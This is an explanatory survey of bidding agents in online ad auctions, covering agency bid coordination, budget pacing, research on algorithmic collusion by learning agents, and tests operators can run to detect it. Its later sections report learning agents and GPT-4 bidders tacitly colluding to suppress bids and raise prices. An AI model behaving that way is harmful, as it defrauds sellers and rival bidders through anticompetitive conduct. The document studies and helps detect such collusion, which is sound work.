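A platform can test for such incentives by simulation. It picks one owner, assumes a true value and budget for that owner, and runs the agents while varying that owner's report and holding the others fixed. Each run must last until average prices and wins stop changing, and the platform must calculate the owner's payoff from the assumed true value. It should then repeat the test with several bidders, values that vary from round to round, and rivals that also misreport. If a false report earns the owner a clearly higher payoff than a truthful one, the platform should not use reported values or budgets to set reserve prices or measure liquid welfare.

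Owners also need to know that the platform won't use their reports against them. Feng and colleagues cite work showing that even value maximizers may gain by misreporting if the platform can change the auction rules afterwards.

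## Judging an intermediary that bids for several owners

Owners who compete for the same slots can hand their separate budgets to the same agency. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, found that intermediaries were involved in about 75% of the slots in their data on US Google search ads from 2014 to 2017. An agency can help each client spend its budget well. It can also stop its clients from bidding against one another, which lowers their prices at the expense of the seller or other bidders.

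### Withholding a bid

Suppose three advertisers bid 4, 3 and 1 for a slot in a second-price auction. If they bid separately, the first wins and pays 3. If the first two share an agency, the agency can withhold the bid of 3 so that the first pays 1. The second advertiser would have lost anyway. Decarolis and Rovigatti use this example to show how an agency can reduce the seller's revenue.

When budgets are tight, the clients can use the saving to win more slots. Suppose two clients, each with a total budget of 75, enter 200 auctions. Each slot is worth 4 to one client and 3 to the other, and each client has the higher value in half the auctions. An outsider bids 1 in half the auctions and 2.5 in the rest.

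If the clients bid separately, a pacing multiplier of 0.5 fits both budgets. Each client bids 2 on its favorite slots and 1.5 on the others. It wins 50 slots where the outside bid is 1, and pays 1.5 for each because the other client bids that much. If the agency enters only the client that values each slot more, the same 50 slots cost 1 each. Each client then has 25 left, enough for ten more slots at 2.5 each.

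| | Slots per client | Average price, clients | Outsider's slots | Average price, outsider | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bids | 50 | 1.50 | 100 | 2.00 | 350 |
| One client bids | 60 | 1.25 | 80 | 2.50 | 350 |

The clients spend all their money either way, so the seller loses nothing. The outsider wins fewer slots and pays more for each, because the clients can now afford to bid up to 2.5. With ample budgets, the seller loses instead. The clients then win all 200 slots either way, but revenue falls from 600 to 350.

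### Coordinated pacing

*Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops two algorithms for agencies whose clients are utility maximizers and do not pay one another. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022) lets the agency move money between clients so that none wants to leave. Chen and colleagues consider such transfers unrealistic because advertisers mainly want to show more ads.

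An agency provably never needs to enter more than one bid per auction, since further bids from its clients can only raise the price. In Coordinated Pacing (CP), the agency runs adaptive pacing for each client, with a separate price of money μ for each, and enters only the highest of the resulting bids.

If all clients have the same budget and the same distribution of values, each gains more in the long run under CP than it would by running adaptive pacing separately. If the clients are unequal, the weaker one can do worse under CP. Suppose there are no outside bids and one client always values the slot more. When they bid separately, the stronger client pays the weaker one's bids, so it scales down its own bids to save money and loses some slots. Under CP it pays nothing, never scales down and wins every slot, leaving none for the weaker client. In simulations of a similar case, with 1,000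 runs of 20,000 auctions each, the weaker client did worse under CP than by itself.

Hybrid Coordinated Pacing (HP) prevents this by keeping two prices of money for each client. The agency uses the first to simulate separate bidding and work out which client would have outbid the others, and that client represents the group. The second, which is never higher than the first, tracks the client's actual payments and sets its real bid. Each client therefore wins the slots it would have won separately, never at a higher price, and can spend any savings on more slots.

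In the long run, no client does worse under HP than under separate pacing, and all but at most one do strictly better. The exception, if there is one, is a client that wins only when the outside bid is already above the other clients' bids, so withholding those bids saves it nothing. The proof assumes that outside bidders don't react to the agency and that bidders' spending satisfies the strong condition under which Balseiro and Gur proved convergence.

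Chen and colleagues tested both algorithms on about 2.5 million bidding records from five advertisers, which the advertising company iPinYou had released for a competition. They split the records among 5 or 15 clients, simulated the outside bids and ran each setting 20 times over 20,000 auctions. Both algorithms raised the clients' total gain well above what separate pacing achieved. CP's total was slightly higher than HP's, but CP divided the gains less evenly. The improvement grew with the clients' budgets, because well-funded clients that bid separately compete away almost all their gain. The improvement per client was smaller in the larger group.

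The clients in this comparison already pace their bids when they act separately, so the improvement comes from removing competition among them and isn't evidence that an agency manages budgets better.

Clients might also try to gain by understating their budgets. Among otherwise identical clients, this never helps the client who does it under CP, and whether it can help under HP is an open question. It can help under separate pacing. In a simulation with two clients whose true budget rate was 0.50, one declared 0.49. It won about 0.007 less value, but its payments fell by more, so its gain rose by about 0.003. The other client's gain rose by about 0.006. These results assume that the agency knows what each slot is worth to each client. If it has to rely on their reports, a client may exaggerate those values to be chosen more often.

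### Clients that maximize value

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, study clients with a return target of τ = 1 and no budget limit. In every auction, the agency enters only the client with the highest value. The model also covers one advertiser with several campaigns.

Value maximizers bid above value, so they drive one another's prices up further than utility maximizers do. Withholding bids removes this cost, but a lone client that bids high may still win some slots at a loss. Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest values among the clients, and d the highest outside bid. Coordination helps reliably if

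Δ = E[max(v₂ − d, 0) − max(d − v₁, 0)] ≥ 0

Each of N similar clients then gains at least Δ/N per auction in value minus payment, whatever method they use to bid above value. If all values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/6 with four clients and zero with two. If Δ is negative, coordination makes every client worse off under at least one such method.

For a common family of gradient methods, the clients' total value in the long run is at least as high with coordination as without it, even if Δ is negative. The table gives averages per auction from the simulations, with payments calculated as value minus gain.

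| Clients | Value, separate | Value, coordinated | Gain, separate | Gain, coordinated | Payments, separate | Payments, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar | 0.643 | 0.666 | −0.011 | 0.220 | 0.654 | 0.446 |
| 4 similar | 0.774 | 0.800 | −0.077 | 0.302 | 0.851 | 0.498 |
| 5 different | 0.814 | 0.819 | −0.062 | 0.619 | 0.876 | 0.200 |
| 4, iPinYou data | 0.620 | 0.928 | −0.040 | 0.155 | 0.660 | 0.773 |

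A negative gain means that the clients together missed their return targets. Coordination fixed this in every row.

The outsiders fared badly. In the second row, 0.800 is the average of the highest of four values, so the group must have won almost every auction. Guan and colleagues prove that when Δ is at least zero, the clients' bids eventually rise without limit. The group then buys even a slot worth 0.9 to an outsider and 0.6 to its own best client, and covers the loss with profits on cheaper slots. The group's payments fell by 41%, and the seller could recover almost none of that money from outsiders because they won so little. In the iPinYou row, the clients' payments rose because they won so much more.

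When clients differ, the total still improves under somewhat stronger assumptions, but an individual client can lose. The model also assumes that outside bidders don't react.

### Coordinated bids in search auctions

In generalized second-price auctions, outsiders have a reason to lower their own bids in response. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyzes a market in which five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots draw 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The seller's revenue under competitive bidding is 96.

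Suppose an agency represents the first and third advertisers and lowers the third's bid from 2.3 to 1.8. The second advertiser, an outsider, then pays 18 for its ten clicks instead of 23. Its slot is now cheaper, so it has less reason to move up and lowers its own bid from 3.15 to 2.9. This saves the first advertiser 5, and revenue falls to 86. The third advertiser keeps its slot at the same price.

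Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, turned this model into a test. The test infers from each bid what a click would be worth to the advertiser if it were bidding competitively. For an advertiser that bids b for a slot with x clicks, where the slot above draws y clicks and the next bid down is b′,

implied value = (b·y − b′·x) / (y − x)

The statistic J is the implied value of the agency's lower-ranked client minus the implied value of the advertiser just below that client. In the example, J is 3 − 2 = 1 under competition, 0 when the client bids 1.8, and −0.4 when the client bids 1.6. Revenue falls to 82 at the bid of 1.6.

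J = 0 in a single auction is weak evidence of collusion, because the client might really value clicks no more than the advertiser below it does. But search engines adjust bids by quality scores, which change from auction to auction, so a competitive bidder's J should vary above zero. An agency that lowers the bid as far as it can without looking uncompetitive keeps J near zero.

The researchers applied the test to 71 popular keywords on a major search engine, using 12 days of data from around the turn of 2011. On each keyword, one agency represented exactly two advertisers. The median J was clearly positive for 32 keywords, indistinguishable from zero for 36 and clearly negative for 3. They classified the latter two groups, 39 keywords or 55% of the total, as coordinated.

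For the 36 keywords with J near zero, they estimate that competitive bidding would have raised revenue by up to 7.9% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 10.4%). This is an upper bound because it assumes the clients have the highest values consistent with their ranks. Advertisers outside the agency would have paid about three quarters of the difference, so they also benefited from the lower prices. The researchers attribute this share to outsiders lowering their own bids, but an outsider also pays less when the client just below it bids less, as the second advertiser does in the example.

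The classification changes substantially if the test uses the mean of J instead of the median. The share of keywords classified as coordinated rises to 70% if the competitive reference is Yahoo data from 2008, when agency bidding was rarer. The test also ignores budgets. If a client scales down its bids to fit its own budget, its implied value falls, which can push J toward zero without any coordination. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* cites earlier estimates suggesting that budgets are not a primary concern, but that is harder to assume now that budget pacing is standard.

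Decarolis and Rovigatti instead measured what happened when agencies merged. Their data cover nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions and about 6,000 of the largest US online advertisers. Most of these advertisers' agencies belonged to seven networks. They grouped related keywords into markets and studied 21 agency acquisitions by these networks. A large acquisition affects many small markets at once, so revenue trends in any one market are unlikely to have caused the acquisition.

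In markets affected by a merger, the average rise in concentration reduced Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3%. The price per click fell, but the number of keywords and searches did not clearly change. The researchers calculated revenue from average prices, search volumes and click rates because they couldn't observe it directly. The estimate leaves out Google's later responses and combines the effects of coordinated bids with those of better data and stronger bargaining.

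### Who benefits and who pays

Agencies can help owners bid better as well as suppress competition. After advertisers in the same data joined an agency, the average number of keywords they bid on rose from about 250 to nearly 500, and the average price they paid per click fell from about $4 to $3. An owner with a small budget may gain a lot from an agency that finds cheaper keywords and paces its bids. These averages don't isolate that benefit, though, since advertisers may join an agency because they have been bidding badly.

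Lower prices can also offset the market power of a dominant seller such as Google, which earned 75–80% of search advertising revenue from 2016 to 2018. Advertisers in competitive industries may pass some of the savings on to consumers, but agencies keep part of the savings. Decarolis and Rovigatti put typical agency fees at about 17% of spending, based on figures from display advertising.

If a platform raises its reserve prices to recover revenue, small advertisers that bid near the reserve may have to pay more or drop out, even if they never used the agency. Competition between agencies may not restore the revenue. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta show that when several agencies each bid for more than one client, there may be no stable set of bids, as can happen in first-price auctions.

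A platform that offers its own bidding tool has a different conflict of interest. It sells the slots, so it has little reason to withhold a client's bid, but it may gain when clients overpay. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) describes a service that gives each advertiser its own agent and includes the platform's wider goals in the design problem.

### Telling budget management from a bidding ring

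A bidding ring is a group of bidders who hold back from competing with one another. Falling revenue is weak evidence of a ring, because tight budgets also lower revenue, and in the 200-auction example the agency withheld bids without reducing revenue. Whether a ring run by an agency is lawful is a separate question.

A better test is whether a client's bid depends on who else the agency represents. Budget management sets a bid from the client's own value, remaining money and expected prices. An auditor with the agency's logs can compare the client's bids for similar slots at the same μ, with and without another client in the auction. If the bid drops whenever another client is present, the client's budget doesn't explain the drop. The clearest case is when a client has money to spare, so its μ is zero, but the agency bids nothing for it on a valuable slot. The agency is then holding that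 client back for another's benefit.

The auditor can also replay the auctions with each client pacing separately, much as HP does internally. If actual payments are well below the replayed ones, the agency is probably saving money by withholding bids. In generalized second-price auctions, a replay that keeps outsiders' bids fixed leaves out the saving that comes from their reactions.

Without the logs, an investigator can study what happens when two rivals' agencies merge. If the clients' bids drop soon afterwards but their budgets don't change, that suggests coordination. The J test can add evidence, but only for auctions in which the clients still bid against each other. An agency can avoid such auctions by giving clients different keywords, postal areas or times of day. Decarolis and Rovigatti found that after mergers, advertisers bid less often on searches for other companies' brands.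 Some of this division is efficient, since ads work better in some places than in others. It looks more like a bidding ring if a client with money left gives up slots that had been profitable for it and another client of the same agency takes them over.

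## Finding collusion among bidders that learn separately

An agency can hold back one client's bid to help another. When every owner runs a separate learning agent, nobody can do this, but bids can still settle well below the competitive level. The agents may have learned to punish a rival that competes, they may have explored too little to find better bids, or the errors in their estimates may be correlated. Sellers' agents can charge high prices for the same reasons, and the best-known experiment was about sellers.

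### Learned punishment

Two firms with similar products would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each could gain for a while by undercutting the other. High prices can last if undercutting sets off a price war that costs the undercutter more than it gained. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) use the word collusion only for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments. They tested whether software could learn to collude in this sense by trial and error.

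Their agents use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the reward from that action now plus the discounted rewards that follow. After each round it updates the entry it used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, η the step size and γ the weight on future rewards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time. In the main experiment, two firms chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round.

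The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. In the case they examined most closely, it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in the next round, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the agent that made it. After a small forced cut, both agents then lowered their prices below the forced price, which is hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to a stable level.

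Collusion largely disappeared when the agents could not remember past prices or gave little weight to the future. At a discount factor of γ = 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for about 12 percentage points of that.

With middling settings, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, or 170 days in an unchanging market at the shoe shop's 5,000 auctions a day. Each pair of agents had also trained together. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) instead let owners choose among agents trained beforehand, which then met unfamiliar rivals for a limited time. When the firms had equal costs, every type of agent tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Among Q-learners, collusion weakened when play was shorter, and unequal costs suppressed it substantially. Unequal costs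 had mattered less in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, where the profit gain was still 71% in the most unequal case.

### Low bids without punishment

In auctions, agents that cannot punish each other may still bid low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran two Q-learners that each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each agent's only memory of earlier auctions was one payoff estimate for each bid. Over 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the price settled at 0.95 in second-price auctions, as theory predicts for a single auction. In first-price auctions it averaged 0.24.

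Suppose two agents each value an item at 1 and bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so that each wins half the time and gains 0.35 per auction on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and gains 0.65, so it keeps bidding 0.35. The other now loses, so it tries different bids and may also start bidding 0.35. Each then gains only 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 each gained when both bid 0.30. Their estimates of the gain from bidding 0.30 are still high because neither has used that bid lately, so both soon return to it. Bids keep cycling at a low level without either agent punishing the other.

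A second-price auction lacks the downward half of this cycle. The winner pays the same however far its bid exceeds its rival's, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations for the gap between first-price and second-price auctions. The gap remained when agents could only experiment with neighboring bids, and when bids started low in both formats. When they added an artificial pull toward lower bids, second-price bids fell too. First-price bids also stayed low over 100 million auctions in which the agents never stopped exploring and made one bid in a thousand at random.

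In their simulations, first-price bids rose close to the competitive level when the platform revealed the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, an agent can update its estimates for all bids after every auction, so it learns at once that 0.30 would lose against 0.35 and corrects its outdated estimate. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions.

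In a later paper, Calvano and his co-authors distinguished genuine collusion, which relies on learned punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which agents have explored too little to find a profitable deviation. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) describes this distinction and reports a proof by Douglas and co-authors that certain learners without randomness always reach collusive outcomes in repeated games, whereas persistent random exploration prevents this. The low bids of Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents don't fit neatly into either category, because they involve no punishment but persist when the agents keep exploring, at least at a low rate.

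### Errors that move together

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore what rivals charge. In one of their markets, two sellers each face expected demand of

2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 · (rival's price)

If both sellers know this formula and compete, each charges 1.56. But if they don't know it and their prices rise and fall together, then when a seller raises its price by 1, its rival does the same, and the seller's demand drops by only 0.6. A seller that ignores its rival therefore concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. It fits demand as 2.5 − 0.6 times its price and charges 2.08, the price the two would choose as a cartel. If the prices instead move independently, each seller measures its own effect correctly and both end up charging 1.56.

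In simulations that all used the same settings, with an exploration rate that suits a monopolist, some pairs of sellers ended near the competitive price, others near the cartel price and others in between. If exploration doesn't fade, prices converge to the competitive level, but each seller keeps losing profit on its experiments. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimates earn more than those that don't, so an owner has no lasting reason to leave them out.

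Q-learners can make a related mistake. Rawat reports that Banchio and Mantegazza found that when such agents explore rarely, their estimation errors become correlated and their actions synchronize. A bidding agent that looks only at its own results could be misled in much the same way. If two agents lower their bids together, each still wins about half the auctions, so it could conclude that bidding lower doesn't reduce its wins.

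### Why low regret does not prevent collusion

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ran two standard no-regret methods, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. Both converged to competitive prices. Low regret does not explain this result, because they also prove that no-regret agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a version of the game.

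In that version, production costs nothing and customers always buy from one of the two firms. A firm charging p against a rival charging r earns p/(1 + e^(p−r)), and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both firms charge 10 in about 99% of rounds and switch together to 1,000 in the rest. Each earns 5 in the common rounds and 500 in the rare ones, or 9.90 on average. A firm that charged about 8 in every round, to undercut the price of 10, would average only 7.06 because it would miss the profit from the rare rounds. The best fixed price, about 993, averages 9.82, almost all of it from the rare rounds. Since no fixed price does better than the scheme, neither firm has any regret.

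Nisan and Zerah therefore look for a different property. Call an action a δ-dominated by another action a′ if a has done at least as well as a′ in no more than a fraction δ of the rounds so far:

#{s ≤ t : rₛ(a) ≥ rₛ(a′)} ≤ δt

Here rₛ(a) is what action a would have earned in round s. An agent is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays an action that has almost always been worse than some alternative. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that the agent plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run, whatever its rivals do.

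When all agents have this property, they stop using high prices, starting with the highest. If the highest available price is 10, the best reply to a rival charging 10 is about 8.05, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. Every price above 8.05 therefore earns less than 8.05 does, whatever the rival charges, so both agents stop using those prices. They then stop using prices above 6.37 for the same reason, then those above 4.99, then 3.92, and so on toward 2. They drop very low prices in the same way. The only prices left are within two steps of the competitive price, where a step is the largest gap between neighboring prices. The scheme with prices of 10 and 1,000 fails at the start, because a price of 993 always earns more than a price of 1,000.

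The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It covers many methods, including all mean-based learners, multiplicative weights with a shrinking step size, and any method with low swap regret. Giving an agent memory doesn't by itself change this, because an agent that runs a separate copy of such a method for each of finitely many situations is still domination-avoiding.

The result does not apply to Q-learning, because Q-learning also counts future rewards. A Q-learning agent may have found that undercutting raises its profit now but leads to a price war, so it keeps charging a price that is worse in almost every round taken alone. A domination-avoiding agent cannot give up an immediate gain for a later one, and Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limit of their result. More capable agents will often be able to look ahead.

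### From prices to bids

The elimination theorem holds for any finite game, but it rules out almost no bids in an ordinary auction. Two losing bids both earn zero, so a bid of 0.50 does not strictly dominate a bid of 0.05 as long as the rival might bid more than both.

Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price example confirms that the guarantee doesn't carry over. Their multiplicative-weights agents are domination-avoiding, yet the winner paid little more than half the competitive price.

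In first-price auctions, mean-based agents end up near the competitive price if their bids converge, as described earlier. Kolumbus and Nisan add that agents with low swap regret reach that price on average even if they don't converge, because every correlated equilibrium has the same outcome. Neither result applies to Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents, because they weigh future rewards heavily (γ = 0.99) and learn only from the bids they try.

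None of these results covers budgets. Like a colluding Q-learner, an agent that saves money for better slots gives up an immediate gain for a later one, but its reason is legitimate.

### What moves revenue most

Most of these experiments changed one or two factors at a time. Rawat varied many at once, in six experiments of 192 to 1,024 simulation runs each. Most factors were set either low or high, and the runs combined these settings so that he could separate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors.

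Two experiments used Q-learning. The larger varied ten factors: auction format, number of bidders, reserve price, step size, weight on the future, starting estimates, exploration method, how exploration faded, whether agents updated one estimate or all of them, and whether they saw the last winning bid. Two more experiments used contextual bandits, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which predict the immediate payoff of each bid from current information and ignore later consequences. LinUCB adds a bonus to bids whose payoff is uncertain. Thompson sampling draws a random guess from its current beliefs and makes the bid that would be best if the guess were right.

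In the last two experiments, agents had budgets that renewed every 1,000 auctions. A tight budget was a quarter of the expected value of winning every slot, and a loose budget was the full value. One set of agents used a multiplicative version of the μ rule, and the other used a controller that reacts to both the current gap in cumulative spending and the sum of past gaps.

| Agents | Strongest factor | Change in revenue | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price relative to second-price |
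|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 4 bidders instead of 2 | +21% | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% |
| Q-learning, varying values | 4 bidders instead of 2 | +24% | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% |
| LinUCB | 4 bidders instead of 2 | +57% | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | 4 bidders instead of 2 | +21% | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% |
| Pacing, μ rule | Loose budgets instead of tight | +94% | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% |
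| Pacing, controller | Loose budgets instead of tight | +72% | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% |

The change in revenue is a percentage of average revenue in that experiment. Revenue is per auction in the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two. The 1% difference in the first row is not statistically significant.

The number of bidders mattered most when there were no budgets. With budgets, how tight they were mattered most, although going from two to four bidders still raised revenue by 54% of the average under the μ rule and 37% under the controller. A tenfold change in how strongly the controller reacted made almost no difference to revenue.

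Rawat concludes that market structure matters far more than the settings of the algorithm. The weight the algorithm puts on future rewards is a partial exception. In the first experiment, raising it from 0 to 0.95 cut revenue by 11% of the average. His coefficients imply that the drop was 18% with two bidders and 4% with four. This fits the theory that bidders who value the future can sustain low bids, especially when they have few rivals.

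The first row also limits how far Banchio and Skrzypacz's result extends. In Rawat's fixed-value experiment, two Q-learners paid about 0.76 on average in first-price auctions and 0.70 in second-price auctions. His agents began by bidding entirely at random and explored much longer than theirs, half of them ignored the future, and half the runs had a reserve price of 0.5. The remedy of updating all estimates at once did not help there either, and was associated with slightly lower revenue, even in first-price auctions.

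### Choosing a format by revenue

Second-price auctions earned more when agents were contextual bandits, but first-price auctions earned more when agents paced a budget. A platform that chose its format for the wrong kind of agent could lose a lot of revenue. For example, moving the budget-pacing agents from first-price to second-price auctions would cut revenue by 22%.

A revenue difference between auction formats does not by itself show that bidders are suppressing their bids. In the Q-learning experiment with varying values, equilibrium revenue is the same in both formats. It is 0.33 with two bidders and between 0.50 and 0.60 with four, depending on how closely bidders' values are tied to one another's information. According to Rawat's coefficients, actual revenue with two bidders was about 0.40 in both formats, above the equilibrium level. With four bidders, it was 0.57 in second-price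 auctions, within the equilibrium range, and 0.46 in first-price auctions, below that range.

The revenue advantage of first-price auctions under pacing depends on what the agents maximize and how large their budgets are. Under the μ rule, it came entirely from utility maximizers, who paid about 30% more in first-price auctions. Value maximizers paid the same under both payment rules, probably because they spend their budgets either way. With the controller, first-price auctions earned about 41% more when budgets were loose and 6% more when they were tight.

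Part of this advantage may be temporary. Rawat's pacing agents apply one multiplier in both formats, so a utility maximizer with plenty of money gains almost nothing in a first-price auction. Owners who notice this will switch to agents that bid lower, and the seller's extra revenue should shrink.

The safest course for a platform is to simulate both formats with the agents and budgets its bidders use, and to repeat the comparison when those agents change. The length of the simulation also affects the comparison. In the Q-learning experiment with varying values, second-price auctions earned more at the end of the run, but revenue over the whole run was statistically indistinguishable between the two formats.

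### How pacing imitates collusion

In the even second-price equilibrium of the earlier market with bidders A and B, each bidder spends its whole budget of 2.4 to win its favorite slot. With ample budgets, each would bid its full value and pay 6. An observer who knows their values but not their budgets would see each bidder keeping to its own slot at prices 60% below the competitive level, even though the two have not coordinated.

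Rawat warns about this kind of false alarm, and his own measure can produce one. His suppression ratio compares pacing agents' bids with what bidders without budgets would bid, so agents that merely stay within their budgets can count as suppressing bids.

Pacing agents also lower their bids at the same time. When traffic is heavier than usual, each agent's budget must cover more auctions, so they all bid less. They can even appear to retaliate. When a rival suddenly bids high and takes slots from a pacing agent, the agent spends less than planned and raises its bids, then lowers them once its spending is back on target. On a chart of bids, this looks like the punishment and gradual return that Calvano and colleagues found.

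### Testing for the cause

An operator who suspects collusion can run the following tests on copies of the agents in a simulation. The order matters because the early tests take little compute and can rule out innocent explanations for the later results.

A test for collusion should start with a competitive benchmark that includes the budgets. For agents that pace with a single multiplier, the benchmark is a pacing equilibrium at their actual budgets and values. If observed revenue matches it, budgets are enough to explain the low bids. The benchmark may be a range, since second-price auctions can have several pacing equilibria and a coarse set of allowed bids can create more. For example, if two bidders each value an item at 1 and bid in steps of 0.1, any shared first-price bid from 0.8 to 1 is an equilibrium, so a price of 0.8 can arise without collusion. The test can miss a problem if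 the operator relies on declared budgets, because owners may have understated them to lower prices.

If bids are still below the benchmark or the budgets are uncertain, an analyst can give every agent more money, let bids settle and compute the benchmark again. Bids that rise to the new benchmark were low because money was tight. A smaller rise is weak evidence of this, since value maximizers bid more whenever they have more to spend. If bids stay low although every agent has money to spare, something other than budgets is keeping them low, though agents that adapt slowly may need a long run before they respond. For utility maximizers in first-price auctions, the new benchmark must be below the bidder's value, because a sensible bidder bids less than its value even with unlimited funds.

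In the next test, which Calvano and colleagues used, the researcher stops the agents from learning, forces one of them to compete for a short time by bidding higher, and watches the others. If the agents have learned to punish deviations, the rivals would raise their bids in response, making the deviation unprofitable, and then return to the old level. To rule out pacing, the researcher can repeat the test without a deviation but withdraw enough slots to cause the same drop in the other agents' spending. A pacing agent will raise its bids just as before, while an agent that punishes deviations should not.

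A lack of punishment doesn't show that the market is competitive. A test for punishment would find none among Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents, even though they pay a quarter of the competitive price. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the trained agents they examined, and suggest that realistic collusion may not require such threats.

Low bids without punishment may come from poor information. One way to test this is to retrain the agents with more random bids, or tell them the lowest bid that would have won, then switch off the extra exploration and measure revenue. If bids rise and stay up, the agents had been missing profitable bids. Otherwise the result is ambiguous, because low bids survived constant exploration in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, and in the pricing game agents that explored more tended to collude more. Measuring revenue while agents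 are still experimenting can also mislead, because random bids change prices directly. In Rawat's bandit experiments, revenue was 7% to 8% lower with more exploration.

Finally, the operator can add an independent bidder with its own budget. Revenue will almost certainly rise, but it would also rise in a competitive market. In Rawat's setting where bidders' values vary and don't depend on one another's information, the benchmark rises from 0.33 with two bidders to 0.60 with four. The operator should therefore check whether revenue moves closer to the benchmark, recomputed to include the new bidder and its budget. If it does, the low bids depended on there being few rivals, which is consistent with collusion but also with other kinds of faulty learning. If the gap remains, the new bidder may have learned to bid low as well. Profit gains in the pricing game were still 56% with four firms, and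 a third bidder did not eliminate low bids in first-price auctions.

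## Putting language models in charge of bids

The agents in these collusion experiments started with no knowledge of markets and learned by trial and error. A language model already has general knowledge of auctions and rivals from its training text, so an owner can put one in charge of bids by writing a paragraph of instructions.

In a typical design, the software prompts the model each round with the owner's goal, the item's value, recent results and the model's own notes from the round before. The model replies with a bid and new notes. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, GPT-4 set prices for a monopolist and found the best price in all 12 runs. When the researchers erased its notes after each round, it found the best price in only 6 of 12.

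Language models need far fewer rounds than Q-learners, which took 850,000 on average in the pricing game described earlier. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated neighbors trading electricity and found that, in the first rounds, language-model bidders traded more than agents that had to find good prices by experimenting.

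Language models take much longer to make each decision, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 rounds took two to three days, or about three to four minutes each. Faster hardware would help, but an ad auction is over in a fraction of a second, so a language model is more likely to set budgets and targets for a pacing algorithm than to bid in each auction.

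A language model is also harder to test. Its state includes pages of text, so a builder can't calculate an upper limit on a rival's gain the way they can for the proportional controller. Rival owners may also be using the same model without knowing it.

### One sentence in the instructions

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 bidders in repeated first-price auctions. Both valued the item at v, neither had a budget, and each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each bidder received feedback on whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. In the competitive benchmark, both bid v and gain nothing.

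The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 12 runs each. Both asked the agent to maximize long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. One added that lower bids reduce payments and so raise profits when the agent wins. The other added that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true, and neither mentions rivals or cooperation.

Each bidder gained an average of 0.115v per round with the first version and 0.006v with the second. The seller therefore received about 0.77v and 0.99v per round, respectively, so a single sentence reduced its revenue by more than a fifth. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, telling Q-learners the lowest winning bid had made them nearly competitive, but GPT-4 had this information in both versions.

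To find the reason, the same researchers studied a pricing game in which two GPT-4 sellers kept prices above the competitive level. They replaced some agents' notes with sentences about avoiding price wars from other agents' notes, then reran the next round. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices. The notes therefore influence what the agents do, even if they don't fully explain it.

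An instruction can also fail to have the effect economic theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Caring less about future profit should make a seller more willing to undercut, but the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

### More bidders and private messages

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) studies repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform posts payouts and bidders choose when to accept. The bidders are paid for winning, so they gain if they all hold out for more. With few bidders, several language models obtained payouts above the competitive level even though they could not communicate. As the number of bidders grew, payouts fell back to the competitive level.

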